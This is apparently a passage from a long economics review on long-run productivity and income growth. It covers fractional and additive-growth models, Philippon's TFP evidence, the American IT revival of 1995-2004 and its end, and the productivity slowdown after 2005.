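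Mayoral (2005), in *Further evidence on the statistical properties of Real GNP*, prefers a fractional model, which lies between a fixed trend and a unit root. In this model shocks fade, but extremely slowly. Using American data from 1869 to 2001, she could reject a unit root, but a test that started by assuming a fixed trend rejected that too. The model has a memory parameter, d, which is 0 for a fixed trend and 1 for a unit root. With d at 0.7, for example, a 10 percent shock would leave a gap of 3.8 percent after ten years and 1.9 percent after a hundred.

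Her case against the fixed trend is weaker than her case against the unit root. When she simulated a fixed-trend economy, 19 percent of the simulations gave a more extreme result than the actual data, so chance could easily explain the actual result. But her work raises a useful doubt about the breaks, since slow-fading shocks can produce false ones, usually near the middle of the sample. The middle of her sample is 1935, and most of the American breaks in these studies fall between 1929 and 1955.

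All these samples end by about 2010, so they include little of the slowdown after 2005. A few more years of data would not have helped much, because breaks near the end of a series are the hardest to detect.

### The choice of the United States

Economists study the United States as the frontier because it took the lead in productivity and mostly kept it, which nobody could have been sure of in advance. *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries* (Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, 2014) puts Australia and Britain in the lead in 1890 and has the United States overtaking Britain just after the First World War. Other estimates put the overtaking in the 1890s.

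An economist who had picked Britain in 1890 would have charted a much less steady trend. British output per hour grew only 0.7 percent a year before the First World War. Kejriwal and Lopez find that growth in British income per person rose from 1.11 to 1.78 percent a year after 1919. Australian growth would have looked even less steady, at least in the two-break results.

This is a selection effect, but it explains only part of the American record. Choosing a country that kept the lead tends to exclude large slowdowns relative to its rivals, because a country whose growth slowed permanently while others kept growing would have lost the lead. A country that sped up would also have kept the lead, so the absence of a clear acceleration in the United States still needs another explanation.

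Canada is a partial check on the United States result, because it was not selected for being the leader and its trend is about as steady. But the two countries have close commercial and technological ties, and both escaped the destruction that the world wars brought to Europe and Japan. Their records are therefore stronger evidence that growth can stay steady without such a shock than that it must stay steady.

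Following one country also hides changes in growth at the frontier. A series that tracked whichever country was in front would begin with slow British growth and continue with faster American growth. Ben-David and Papell report Paul Romer's finding that growth in the leading countries had risen since 1700. Frontier growth can therefore rise when the leader changes, even if growth within each leading country stays fairly constant.

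### Long waves in output per hour

Productivity growth varied much more than growth in income per person, even in the United States. Bergeaud and colleagues assembled output per hour and TFP for thirteen countries from 1890 to 2012, then smoothed the annual growth rates to show movements lasting about thirty years or more. They found one large wave and a later, smaller one.

The large wave followed the second industrial revolution, which brought electricity, the internal combustion engine and modern chemicals. Before the First World War, American output per hour had grown about 1.6 percent a year and TFP about 1 percent. Growth in both sped up in the 1920s, turned negative for five years in the Depression and reached around 5 percent a year after 1933, partly because the economy was recovering from the slump. Growth then slowed after the Second World War, with a statistically significant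 downward break at the end of the 1960s. The smaller wave came with information technology and had started to fade by the mid-2000s.

Europe and Japan had their own large wave only after 1945. Inventors had built a practical dynamo by 1867, but American factories did not widely convert to electricity until after 1914. Owners had steam engines that still worked, and they had to redesign whole buildings to benefit fully from electric motors. Such long delays make it hard to match a technology to a change in growth by date alone.

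The turning points of the waves depend partly on the method, so they are less certain than the large difference in growth between decades. Smoothing can create waves out of random fluctuations, and Bergeaud and colleagues stress that the amount of smoothing matters greatly. In their separate tests for breaks, they assumed a break at the end of each war.

That difference also appears in unsmoothed averages. In Gordon's figures, growth in output per hour was 1.07 percentage points lower from 1970 to 2006 than from 1920 to 1970. Growth in output per person fell by only 0.71 points because hours per person stopped declining, which offset about a third of the productivity slowdown.

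However, output per hour may exaggerate the slowdown in technology. Additional workers and hours tend to add less output than earlier ones, so higher employment can lower average productivity even if technology improves as fast as before. Bergeaud and colleagues cite an estimate that two thirds of the American slowdown after the war came from higher employment and a smaller decline in working hours. The shape of the waves also depends on how TFP growth is modeled. If TFP grows by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, the American record has a single break, around 1930.

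The large wave is still evidence that a new technology can raise growth for decades without starting a new growth mode. Productivity growth in the United States was about a percentage point higher for half a century and then fell back to roughly its old rate. AI could raise growth for just as long, after which growth could fall back again.

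## Whether productivity grows by a constant percentage or a constant amount

In *Additive Growth* (2022), the New York University economist Thomas Philippon argues that American TFP has risen by roughly the same amount every year since the 1930s, so its percentage growth rate has been falling. He disputes the assumption behind the trend tests on income per person, which treat a constant percentage rate as normal and look for departures from it.

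Leaving out random shocks, the two models of TFP are:

exponential growth: A next year = A × (1 + g)

additive growth: A next year = A + b

If TFP starts at 1 in 1947 and rises by 0.025 every year, which is close to Philippon's estimate, it grows 2.5 percent in the first year. After 40 years it has doubled, so the same 0.025 is growth of only 1.25 percent.

| Year | TFP, adding 0.025 a year | Growth rate (%) | TFP, growing 2.5 percent a year |
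|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.0 | 2.50 | 1.0 |
| 1987 | 2.0 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 2007 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 4.4 |
| 2027 | 3.0 | 0.83 | 7.2 |

Philippon fitted both models to data from 1947 to 1983, which they fit about equally well, and extended them to 2019. Actual TFP stayed close to the straight line and ended far below the exponential curve. In the idealised example, an economist in 1983 would have estimated growth of about 1.8 percent a year and predicted a level of 3.6 for 2019, but the true level was 2.8.

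In a later version of the paper, Philippon (2023) checked how often luck alone would produce such a result. He simulated 5,000 economies in which TFP grew by a constant percentage plus random shocks. The additive model beat the constant-percentage model by as much as it does in the real data in about 2 percent of these economies. Among those in which growth happened to slow, it did so in 4 percent. This is good evidence against a single fixed percentage rate, but it doesn't rule out a percentage rate that changed over time.

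### The test on ten-year forecasts

Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, allow for this by letting both b and g drift from year to year. (Callum Jones, of the Federal Reserve Board, is a different economist from Charles Jones.) They use American data from 1890 to 2022, excluding the war years 1942 to 1946. For each year, they estimate b and g from the data up to that point and calculate the probability each model gives to every possible level of TFP ten years later. They then count the actual level as evidence for whichever model gave it a higher probability.

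Callum Jones and colleagues start with a 90 percent probability on the exponential model and update it cautiously. Suppose the additive model's accumulated lead in log probability is 20. Standard Bayesian updating would multiply the odds in its favour by e^20, or about 485 million. They count only a quarter of the lead, which multiplies the odds by e^5, or about 148, and raises the additive model's probability from 10 to 94 percent. Some caution is necessary because the forecasts overlap, with more than a hundred of them covering only about a dozen separate decades.

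The data are inconclusive until about 1960. Growth before the First World War was too slow to distinguish the two models, and then the annual increments jumped around 1930. Robert Solow noticed in 1957 that there "does seem to be a break at about 1930", but his data ended in 1949, too early to show which model was right. From the 1970s the data favor the additive model, and its probability stays close to 1 apart from a short dip in the 2000s.

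Part of the additive model's success could come from how it handles volatility rather than from its trend. Percentage swings in TFP have become smaller over time, and the additive model predicts this because a shock of constant size is a smaller percentage of a higher level. But the additive model still does better when both models allow the size of shocks to change between periods. It is also more accurate when judged on central forecasts alone, with a typical ten-year error of 0.26 compared with 0.40 for the exponential model, on a scale where TFP was 1 in 1890. The result is the same if each model has two breaks in its trend, or if the exponential model has one more break than the additive model.

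The test compares only two candidates, though, and Callum Jones and colleagues accept that they couldn't reject a curve that bends upward less than an exponential.

Across 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors are 30 to 60 percent higher than the linear model's, with one exception, which is Ireland according to the paper's text and Greece according to its table. TFP in Korea and Taiwan has also risen almost linearly, while China's record is ambiguous. These results are weaker evidence about the frontier, because many of the countries were catching up with the United States, and growth usually slows as a country catches up. In the July 2026 version, Callum Jones and colleagues make their strongest claim only for the United States and describe the international data as consistent with it.

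### What professional forecasters expect

Callum Jones and colleagues also looked at predictions of output per hour from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the White House's Council of Economic Advisers. They converted these into TFP forecasts and found that both sets fit the additive model much better, except for the Council's unusually optimistic forecasts from 2017 to 2021. They argue that forecasters, unlike theorists, have a reason to use whatever model works. The additive model's forecasts were even more accurate than the forecasters' predictions, especially between 2010 and 2020.

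But forecasters who believe in exponential growth would produce almost the same numbers if they lowered their growth rate after a slowdown. If TFP is growing 1 percent a year, it will rise 10.0 percent over ten years under additive growth and 10.5 percent under exponential growth. The surveys are good evidence that experts did not expect a return to postwar growth rates, but weak evidence about whether growth is additive or exponential.

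### From TFP to income per person

How can TFP rise in a straight line while income per person looks exponential? Part of the answer is capital. Better technology makes more machines worth buying, so once investment has caught up, output per hour is proportional to

A^(1/(1−α))

With α at 0.3, the value in Philippon's data, the exponent is 1.43, so doubling TFP multiplies output per hour by 2.7. The table shows the idealised example with this exponent applied, alongside Charles Jones's figures for income per person. The two measures are roughly comparable because hours per person changed little between 1970 and 2006.

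| Period | Output per hour if TFP is additive (% a year) | Actual income per person (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1973 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 1995–2007 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 1950–2007 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

The match is very good up to 1995 and poor after that. Capital raises the growth rate but doesn't stop it from falling, because output per hour always grows 1.43 times as fast as TFP.

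Over the whole period since 1890, the constant-amount account depends mainly on a break around 1930. With TFP set to 1 in 1890, Philippon estimates that it rose by 0.017 a year until 1933 and by 0.057 a year afterwards. Its growth rate therefore fell from 1.7 to 1.0 percent, jumped to 3.3 percent and began to fall again. On this account, the straight line on the logarithmic chart covers two periods, in each of which the growth rate declined, that happen to average near 2 percent. This requires some luck, as the other explanations of steady growth do, because the break had to be about the right size and come at about the right time.

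The economist Tyler Cowen objected in *Additive Growth* (Marginal Revolution, 2022) that the model fits TFP better than GDP, which looked exponential in advanced economies until recently. Philippon finds that a quadratic curve fits American GDP per person since 1890 slightly better than an exponential curve, which misses the final value by 13 percent. But both fit so closely that he considers this kind of comparison meaningless and relies on forecasts instead.

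Cowen also doubts that TFP measures anything real. If new ideas increasingly come built into the equipment firms buy, statisticians may count the gains as investment, and TFP will seem to slow when innovation has not. Output per hour includes those gains either way, and an exponential curve fitted to it up to 1983 also predicts too much growth. So this kind of mismeasurement can't explain the whole slowdown, although it could affect how straight the TFP line looks.

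Education is a more serious complication because Philippon's preferred series counts a better-educated workforce as part of TFP. In a series that removes the effect of education, the fitted annual increment shrinks by about 40 percent between 1947 and 2019, although chance could explain the decline. Philippon concedes that growth may slow if the country cannot repeat the educational gains of the twentieth century. The additive trend may therefore depend on one of the temporary inputs that Charles Jones identified.

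The data also fit about equally well if each worker's efficiency rises by a constant amount and schooling is counted separately. The yearly gain in income then eventually stops growing once schooling levels off. In Philippon's preferred version, the yearly gain keeps growing forever, even as the percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

### The breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930

A single straight line doesn't fit several centuries of growth, so Philippon joins several together. For the years before 1890, he estimates TFP from British income per person. The growth rates at the end of each segment follow from his estimates of the starting rates.

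| Segment | Country | TFP growth at the start (%) | TFP growth at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | Britain | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 1830–1930 | Britain | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 1930–2019 | United States | 3.26 | 0.86 |

The jump in 1930 looks larger here than it was in either country, because the table switches from Britain to the United States.

Peter Coy notes in his New York Times column *Here’s the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth* that economists are wary of such breaks because anyone can make a model fit by adding enough of them. Philippon replied that each break coincides with the spread of major technologies: better farming and cottage industry, then steam and iron, then electricity and the internal combustion engine. He compared the breaks to gear changes in a car, with the last large enough to count as two, and wondered whether AI would be "the fifth gear".

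The 1930 break has the best support. A formal test dates it to 1933, with a plausible range from the late 1920s to the start of the Second World War, and historians regard the 1930s as a time of rapid technical progress. The 1650 break is more doubtful because it comes well before the Industrial Revolution. Philippon also has no data on hours for that period, so longer working hours may explain some of the break. Before 1914 the two models forecast about equally well in many countries, so the case for additive growth depends mainly on the years since 1930.

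In *Is growth linear, not exponential?* (The Roots of Progress, 2022), Jason Crawford finds the twentieth-century evidence for linear growth compelling but Philippon's account of the breaks incomplete. Philippon suggests that a new linear segment has a 0.5 to 1 percent chance of starting in any year, and that its annual increase is some percentage of the productivity level reached when the segment begins. Crawford points out that growth has accelerated over the very long run, so breaks should become larger or more frequent, but the model doesn't include anything that would cause this.

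Over many segments, the model produces exponential growth on average, because each new step is proportional to the level of TFP. With a 1 percent chance of a break each year and an average step of 1.5 percent (the mean of the three so far), TFP would grow about 0.8 percent a year in the long run. Growth is additive only between breaks, so the model is compatible with exponential growth over a millennium.

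Crawford also asks why computers did not cause a break, and whether the next major technology is late. Philippon's odds imply that segments would last 100 to 200 years on average, so by that measure it is not late. Philippon speculates that the effect of electricity was fading by the late 1970s and that information technology then made up for it. If so, the increments are not constant within a segment, and the straight line is only a convenient approximation.

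### Whether ideas add or multiply

Philippon writes that "new ideas add to our stock of knowledge; they do not multiply it." David Weil of Brown University objected in *Here’s the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth* that an invention that makes everyone 5 percent more productive also gives the next inventor a better lab. Philippon answers in his paper that a microscope that leads to new medicines brings a limited gain, and that growth becomes exponential only if those medicines help people build better microscopes, and so on. He accepts that robots building ever better robots would have this effect but calls it a rare exception. People who expect AI to accelerate growth have this same exception in mind.

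Philippon imagines that the changes of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier. American output per hour would now be twice as high if growth were exponential, but about 15 percent higher if it were additive. He finds the smaller figure much more believable. This is a fair argument against models in which φ equals 1, but it is weaker against semi-endogenous theory, where φ is below 1 and the benefit of an early start also fades.

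Weil's other objection is that the pace of invention depends on how much research people do, which varies. Callum Jones and colleagues suggest that φ is close to zero, which would give constant increments if research effort were constant. But research effort has risen twentyfold since the 1930s while the increments have stayed roughly the same, which fits Charles Jones's estimate of about −2 for φ much better. Callum Jones and colleagues acknowledge that additive growth doesn't solve the puzzle of falling research productivity. If φ is that low, the constant increments have depended on growing research effort and would shrink if it stopped growing.

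### If growth is additive

If TFP kept rising by the same amount each year, its growth rate would fall gradually from about 0.8 percent a year now towards zero. Output per hour would rise by about 65 percent over the next fifty years, compared with 170 percent if it grew at a steady 2 percent a year. Constant increments would also explain the low growth since 2005 without any special cause, because the same increment is a smaller percentage of a higher level.

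The timing and full depth of the slowdown are harder to explain with additive growth. It implies a gradual decline, with output per hour rising about 1.4 percent a year from 2006 to 2016. Gordon's figure is 0.97 percent, after a decade of growth well above the additive path. The model also does not explain the slowdown in the euro area, where annual increments fell by more than half after 1990 while American increments rose slightly.

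A new segment could also begin at any time. Philippon's odds imply a roughly 20 to 40 percent chance of one starting within fifty years, but they are based on only three past breaks. If the step were as large relative to the current level as the one around 1830, growth would stay about where it is now. If it were as large in relative terms as the one around 1930, TFP growth would rise to 3.3 percent a year, and output per hour would roughly quadruple in fifty years. TFP would still take about 30 years to double, and by then its growth rate would have halved again.

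## The information technology revival of 1995 to 2004 and its end

In July 1987 Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American firms had been buying computers for decades, yet output per hour had grown only about 1.5 percent a year since 1973. That rate roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, stayed high for about nine years, and then fell back to its earlier level.

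### The Solow paradox

Solow's remark became known as the Solow paradox. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) describes how economists tried to explain it. Some blamed faulty statistics, while others thought the benefits were still to come. In 1993, Paul Krugman doubted that they would come and worried that productivity growth might fall further.

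Oliner and Sichel's simpler answer, in 1994, was that people had expected too much of computers. They made up less than 1 percent of the inputs to production from 1980 to 1992 and contributed about 0.2 percentage points of the 2.3 percent annual growth in output. Firms that owned many computers still seem to have benefited. According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology, the eight sectors that used computers most increased their stock of them by nearly 20 percent a year between 1973 and 1991, and their output per hour rose relative to that of other sectors.

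### How the accounting divides the revival

Information technology (IT) here means computers, software and communications equipment. It can raise output per hour in three ways. Firms can give workers more IT equipment, which is capital deepening. Chip and computer makers can become more efficient, which is TFP growth in IT production. Firms in other industries can use computers to reorganise work and get more from the same inputs, which appears as TFP growth in the rest of the economy.

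The first two contributions are

IT use = IT capital's share of income × growth of IT capital per hour

IT production = IT output as a share of all output × TFP growth in IT production

If IT capital earns 5 percent of income and grows 15 percent a year per hour worked, it adds 0.75 points to growth. If IT producers account for 6 percent of output and their TFP grows 12 percent a year, they add another 0.72 points. Economists infer the IT producers' TFP growth from prices. If computers get 12 percent cheaper in a year while their makers pay the same prices for labour and materials, the makers must have become about 12 percent more efficient. Economists calculate TFP growth in the rest of the economy as a residual.

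Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, applied this method to American business outside farming:

| Contribution (points a year) | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More IT capital per hour | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| TFP in IT production | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| TFP in the rest of business | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Other capital, skills and adjustments | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
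| Growth of output per hour (%) | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |

The use and production of IT account for about half of the rise in growth after 1995 and a little more than half of the fall after 2004. TFP growth in business outside IT production accounts for the rest of the rise. Its contribution fell by 0.84 percentage points after 2004. This drop and the decline in IT's contribution add up to more than the whole slowdown because the other contributions rose by 0.20 points. TFP growth outside IT production is a residual, so we can't determine from the accounting how much of it computers caused.

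Estimates that stop at 2000 attribute more of the revival to IT. In *Explaining a Productive Decade*, Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007) found that growth rose by 1.04 points, from 1.47 percent in 1973–1995 to 2.51 percent in 1995–2000. IT capital contributed 0.63 points and IT production 0.47. Their sum exceeds the total increase because slower growth in other capital per hour subtracted 0.28 points. An earlier estimate by Oliner and Sichel, summarised by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compared 1996–1999 with 1991–1995 and attributed about 80 percent of the rise to IT.

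Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh also attribute almost 80 percent of the rise in productivity growth to IT. They found that growth rose by 1.21 points, from 1.49 to 2.70 percent, with IT capital contributing 0.61 points and IT production 0.34. The two 2007 studies differ mainly in what they cover. Oliner and colleagues study business outside farming, while Jorgenson and colleagues study the whole private economy and count houses and consumer durables such as cars as capital. Households were acquiring these quickly, so non-IT capital did not reduce growth in their figures.

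Both studies probably slightly overstate chipmakers' technological progress. Chipmakers' profit margins narrowed between 1995 and 2001, so better technology did not cause all of the fall in chip prices.

### Gordon's doubts

Gordon (2000), in *Does the ‘New Economy’ Measure up to the Great Inventions*, accepted that productivity growth had revived but doubted that the revival was broad or lasting. Productivity usually grows faster than its trend when output does, and output was booming. After removing this cyclical effect, he found that trend TFP growth had slowed in the 88 percent of the economy outside durable-goods manufacturing.

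Gordon also expected each further improvement in computers to be less useful, because their speed and memory grew exponentially while people's time to use them did not. Much internet use replaced television or duplicated what mail-order catalogues already offered, and many firms went online mainly to defend their market share. He concluded that the greatest benefits of computers had probably come a decade or more earlier.

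The 2001 recession was a good test of the cyclical argument. Growth in IT investment fell from 22 percent a year to less than 2 percent, but productivity growth rose to 2.86 percent a year for 2000 to 2006 in Oliner and colleagues' figures. Many analysts had expected it to fall too. The contribution of TFP outside IT production rose from 0.36 to 1.17 percentage points. So the revival was more than a boom in output, and it spread well beyond durable manufacturing. But Gordon was right that it would not last, and most forecasters were wrong. In 2007 the two teams of growth accountants still expected productivity growth of about 2.25 to 2.5 percent over the following years.

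### Shops, warehouses and payrolls

Much of the gain outside manufacturing came from wholesale and retail trade. Holman, Joyeux and Kask (2008), in *Labor productivity trends since 2000, by sector and industry*, report that industries that sold IT, as well as those that made it, were among the leaders of the late 1990s surge. In 2001 the McKinsey Global Institute attributed nearly all of the net acceleration to six industries, of which wholesale and retail trade contributed the most. Wal-Mart's large stores and its electronic links with warehouses and suppliers let it sell more per hour of work, and competitors copied its methods to survive.

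McKinsey attributed less of the revival to IT than the growth accountants did, arguing that competition and good management also mattered. The two explanations are compatible. A scanner at the till saves a cashier a few seconds, but the retailer gains more by using the sales data to decide what each lorry should carry, which requires new warehouses, new contracts and different jobs.

Official statistics left out most spending on such reorganisation. Oliner and colleagues cite an estimate that American firms invested about $1 trillion a year from 2000 to 2003 in unrecorded assets such as research, brands and better organisation, nearly as much as their recorded investment. When employees spend a year redesigning a supply chain, their hours count as labour but the new system does not count as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low while they build the system and too high once it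 starts to raise output. Correcting for this makes the gains of the late 1990s look larger and those after 2000 smaller.

Cost-cutting also contributed to productivity growth after 2000. Total hours worked rose 2.1 percent a year in the late 1990s, then fell slightly between 2000 and 2005. Capital per hour kept rising partly because firms spread their equipment over fewer hours. Oliner and colleagues found that the industries whose profits had fallen most by 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains afterwards. They could link IT capital to changes in an industry's productivity growth in the 1990s, but not after 2000.

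### Why the gains stopped

A firm's productivity rises while it reorganises. Once the reorganisation is complete, the firm keeps the gain, but its productivity has no reason to keep growing faster. By 2004 output per hour in American business was about 14 percent higher than it would have been if growth had stayed at 1.56 percent. Growth could then return to 1.56 percent without erasing that gain. Cost-cutting is even harder to repeat, because a firm can't keep producing more with fewer people after it has removed the slack.

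The incentive to buy IT also weakened after 2000 because prices fell more slowly. Adjusted for quality, IT equipment prices fell 3.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, 8.6 percent a year from 1995 to 2000 and 4.8 percent a year from 2000 to 2005. Manufacturing moved abroad too. The share of American business output that came from making computers, chips and communications equipment fell by more than 70 percent from its peak in 2000, so efficiency gains in those industries added less to American growth.

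It is less clear whether the technology slowed. Official prices for microprocessors had almost stopped falling by 2012, but Byrne and colleagues argue that manufacturers' list prices had become a poor guide to what customers paid. Their own price index fell 36 percent a year from 2006 to 2011. Chipmakers also kept introducing a new generation about every two years, compared with every three years before 1993. If Byrne and colleagues are right, rapid progress in chips was not enough to keep productivity growth high, and the end of the reorganisations is a more convincing explanation for the slowdown in productivity than a slowdown in the technology.

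Productivity growth slowed first in the industries that made IT or used it heavily. Oliner and colleagues were already reporting a considerable slowdown in March 2007, before the financial crisis, so the crisis can't have ended the revival, though it may have made the later weakness worse.

### Why Europe largely missed it

European firms could buy the same computers as American firms at similar prices, yet productivity growth in Europe fell. Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer calculated in 2008 that growth in GDP per hour in fifteen European Union countries dropped from 2.4 percent a year in 1973–1995 to 1.5 percent in 1995–2006. In the United States it rose from 1.2 to 2.3 percent. The end of catch-up growth explains some of the European decline, but not why Europe had no revival. Van Ark and his co-authors found the largest gap in services such as trade, finance and business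 services, where American firms were gaining most from IT.

Rules on where shops may be built, when they may open and how firms may dismiss workers are a common explanation, since they make reorganisation slower and more expensive. Management probably mattered as well. Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found that American-owned workplaces in Britain got more output from their IT than workplaces with other foreign owners. The difference was largest in the industries that had led the American revival. IT also became more productive in British workplaces after American multinationals took them over, but not after other multinationals did. All these workplaces operated under British rules, so regulation can't explain the difference.

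The European record also supports the view that reorganisation was essential to the American revival. If cheaper computers had been enough, Europe's economy should have sped up too.

### The dynamo and the computer

Paul David had given a reason for patience in 1990, when the Solow paradox still seemed to hold. He compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that made cheap electric power possible. According to *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart 2026), American factories began adopting electricity in the 1890s, but it did not overtake steam until around 1920, and the conversion took until the 1940s. David called the process "long-delayed and far from automatic".

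In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, and the shafts kept turning even if only one machine was in use. Replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor saved some fuel but left the shafts and belts in place. The larger gains came when manufacturers put a separate motor on each machine. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, often in cheaper single-storey buildings. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's first power stations.

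David made his comparison before the revival, which makes it more persuasive than an explanation devised afterwards. The delay was shorter for computers, with 24 years between Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 and the surge in 1995. In both cases firms had to redesign their work before they saw most of the benefit.

The comparison between IT and electricity is a poor guide to how long the gains last. American productivity growth was about a percentage point higher for half a century after 1920, which made output per hour roughly 65 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Electricity accounts for only part of that gain, because the internal combustion engine and modern chemicals also contributed. The IT revival added about 1.1 points to productivity growth in the whole economy, but only for nine years, so it raised output per hour by about 10 percent.

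Byrne and colleagues thought the IT revolution might only be pausing. Growth during earlier technological revolutions had been uneven, and they suggested that handheld devices and mass connectivity might raise growth after a delay, as personal computers had. A second surge on the scale of the first had not come by the end of 2025. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?*, from the technology think tank ITIF, puts growth in output per hour at 1.6 percent a year since 2007, compared with 2.3 percent from 1947 to 2007. ITIF suggests that personal computers and the internet had reached full adoption before AI and robotics were ready to replace them as a source of growth.

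### A decade above trend

The revival is much harder to see in income per person, which grew 2.13 percent a year from 1995 to 2007, compared with 1.82 percent from 1973 to 1995. Falling hours per person after 2000 offset much of the rise in output per hour. The business sector produces about three quarters of GDP, so if its productivity growth had stayed at the earlier rate and nothing else had changed, income per person would have grown only about 1.3 percent a year from 1995 to 2007.

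That calculation fits the view that 2 percent growth is a stable mode in which, as Jones suggests, new technologies keep growth from slowing. IT did this for about a decade, but no comparable technology took over when its effect faded. The episode is therefore also evidence against the idea that new technologies arrive regularly enough to keep growth steady.

Rising inputs may explain average growth over many decades without explaining swings like the revival of 1995 to 2004. People who think rising inputs have held growth up can point to the IT investment boom as another increase that had to end. But about half of the revival came from TFP growth outside IT production, which rising inputs do not easily explain, because the contribution of workers' skills hardly changed in 1995 and research effort did not jump that year and collapse in 2004.

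The revival is only weak evidence against a future acceleration driven by AI, because computers of that period helped researchers but did not replace them. But a similar rise in productivity growth during the first decade of AI adoption would not show that a new growth mode had begun. In Oliner and colleagues' figures, productivity growth rose in the late 1990s and again after 2000, and the revival still turned out to be a one-time gain.

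## Why productivity growth slowed after 2005

American output per hour grew 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculates that without the slowdown, American GDP in 2015 would have been about 15 percent higher, a difference of $2.7 trillion, or $8,400 per person.

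The size of the slowdown depends on the period it is compared with. Output per hour grew 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly after 2005 than during the IT revival, but only 0.2 points more slowly than from 1974 to 1994, when it grew about 1.5 percent a year.

Other rich countries slowed too. Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues (2022), in *Why is productivity slowing down?*, compare growth in output per hour in five of them:

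| Country | 1996–2005 (% a year) | 2006–2017 (% a year) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.65 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Germany | 1.85 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Japan | 1.68 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| United Kingdom | 2.21 | 0.45 | 1.75 |
| United States | 2.62 | 1.00 | 1.61 |

The Japanese and American periods differ by a few years because of gaps in the data. The end of catch-up growth can't explain the European figures, because these countries were not catching up with the United States between 1996 and 2005 either. The slowdown also extended well beyond rich countries. Barry Eichengreen and two co-authors, quoted by Equitable Growth, report that global TFP growth fell from 1 percent a year in 1996–2006 to about zero by 2014.

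### The slowdown began before the financial crisis

American productivity growth slowed before the recession that followed the housing bust, which makes the recession an unlikely cause of the initial slowdown. The recession began at the end of 2007 and became a worldwide crisis in September 2008, but TFP in the American market economy had peaked in early 2006 and had been falling for nearly two years. Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic (2023), in *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies*, report that TFP rose 14 percent between 1995 and 2007 and only 2 percent over the next twelve years. Statistical tests on data since the Second World War place the breaks in productivity growth in early 1973, late 1995 and early 2006. Another method dates the last change to the end of 2004.

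These breaks are consistent with the tests that found no clear change in the trend growth rate of American income per person since 1870. A speed-up in 1995 and a slowdown ten years later can cancel out in a series that covers more than a century.

In Britain, France and Germany, TFP growth slowed only after 2007, which is much more consistent with the crisis as the cause. But Fernald and colleagues cite an IMF study that found that changes in the TFP of American industries reach Europe three to four years later. A slowdown that started in the United States around 2005 would therefore have reached Europe at about the time of the crisis anyway, so the European dates can't show whether the crisis caused the slowdown.

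Mismeasurement explains only a small part of the slowdown. Some economists suspected that the slowdown was an illusion, because GDP leaves out most of the value of free digital goods such as social networks. But Syverson finds that even the most generous estimate of the internet's value to its users, which includes the value of the time they spend online, is less than a third of the $2.7 trillion in missing output. Nor did productivity slow more in countries where IT makes up more of the economy. *Does the United States have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) finds that official statistics also understated improvements in IT hardware before 2004, when American factories made more of it, so correcting this error makes the slowdown in output per hour larger. Goldin and colleagues still attribute 0.21 percentage points of the American slowdown,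 or 13 percent of it, to mismeasurement.

### Inventions that raise output only once

Gordon argues that the great inventions of the late nineteenth century raised productivity enormously, but that gains like those from first installing running water in a city can happen only once. He thinks computers changed a narrower part of life, mainly entertainment, communication and the handling of information, and that businesses had obtained most of the benefit by the early 2000s. In his view, growth is slow when no great invention is spreading through the economy.

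The best evidence that growth slowed because the gains from IT ended is that growth after 2005 was similar to growth in 1974–1994. If 1.5 percent a year is the normal rate, the end of the IT gains accounts for 1.3 of the 1.5 percentage points of growth that the United States lost. This is an upper limit, because it treats everything above 1.5 percent during the revival as a temporary gain from IT.

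It is hard to test whether recent inventions are less important than earlier ones. Goldin and colleagues see no reason why they should be, since every business depends on information. Syverson notes that the gains from electricity came in several waves, so the gains from IT may do the same. But Goldin and colleagues say optimists have not shown that more gains are on the way, and ideas are getting harder to find, which is a reason to doubt it.

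Gordon also describes four "headwinds": rising inequality, slower progress in education, an ageing population and government debt. These mostly affect household incomes, not output per hour. Inequality changes who receives income, ageing reduces the share of people who work, and debt eventually means higher taxes or lower benefits. Education affects productivity directly, but in Goldin and colleagues' accounting, changes in workers' skills explain none of the American slowdown after 2005.

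### Ageing and the shift to services

According to Goldin and colleagues, the economist Dietrich Vollrath sees slower growth in output per person mainly as a result of success. People live longer, so a smaller share of them work. They are also richer and spend more of their income on services, where productivity tends to grow slowly.

By Gordon's figures, falling hours per person account for 44 percent of the slowdown in growth of output per person after 2006. Ageing caused only part of the fall in hours, since the recession also put millions of people out of work.

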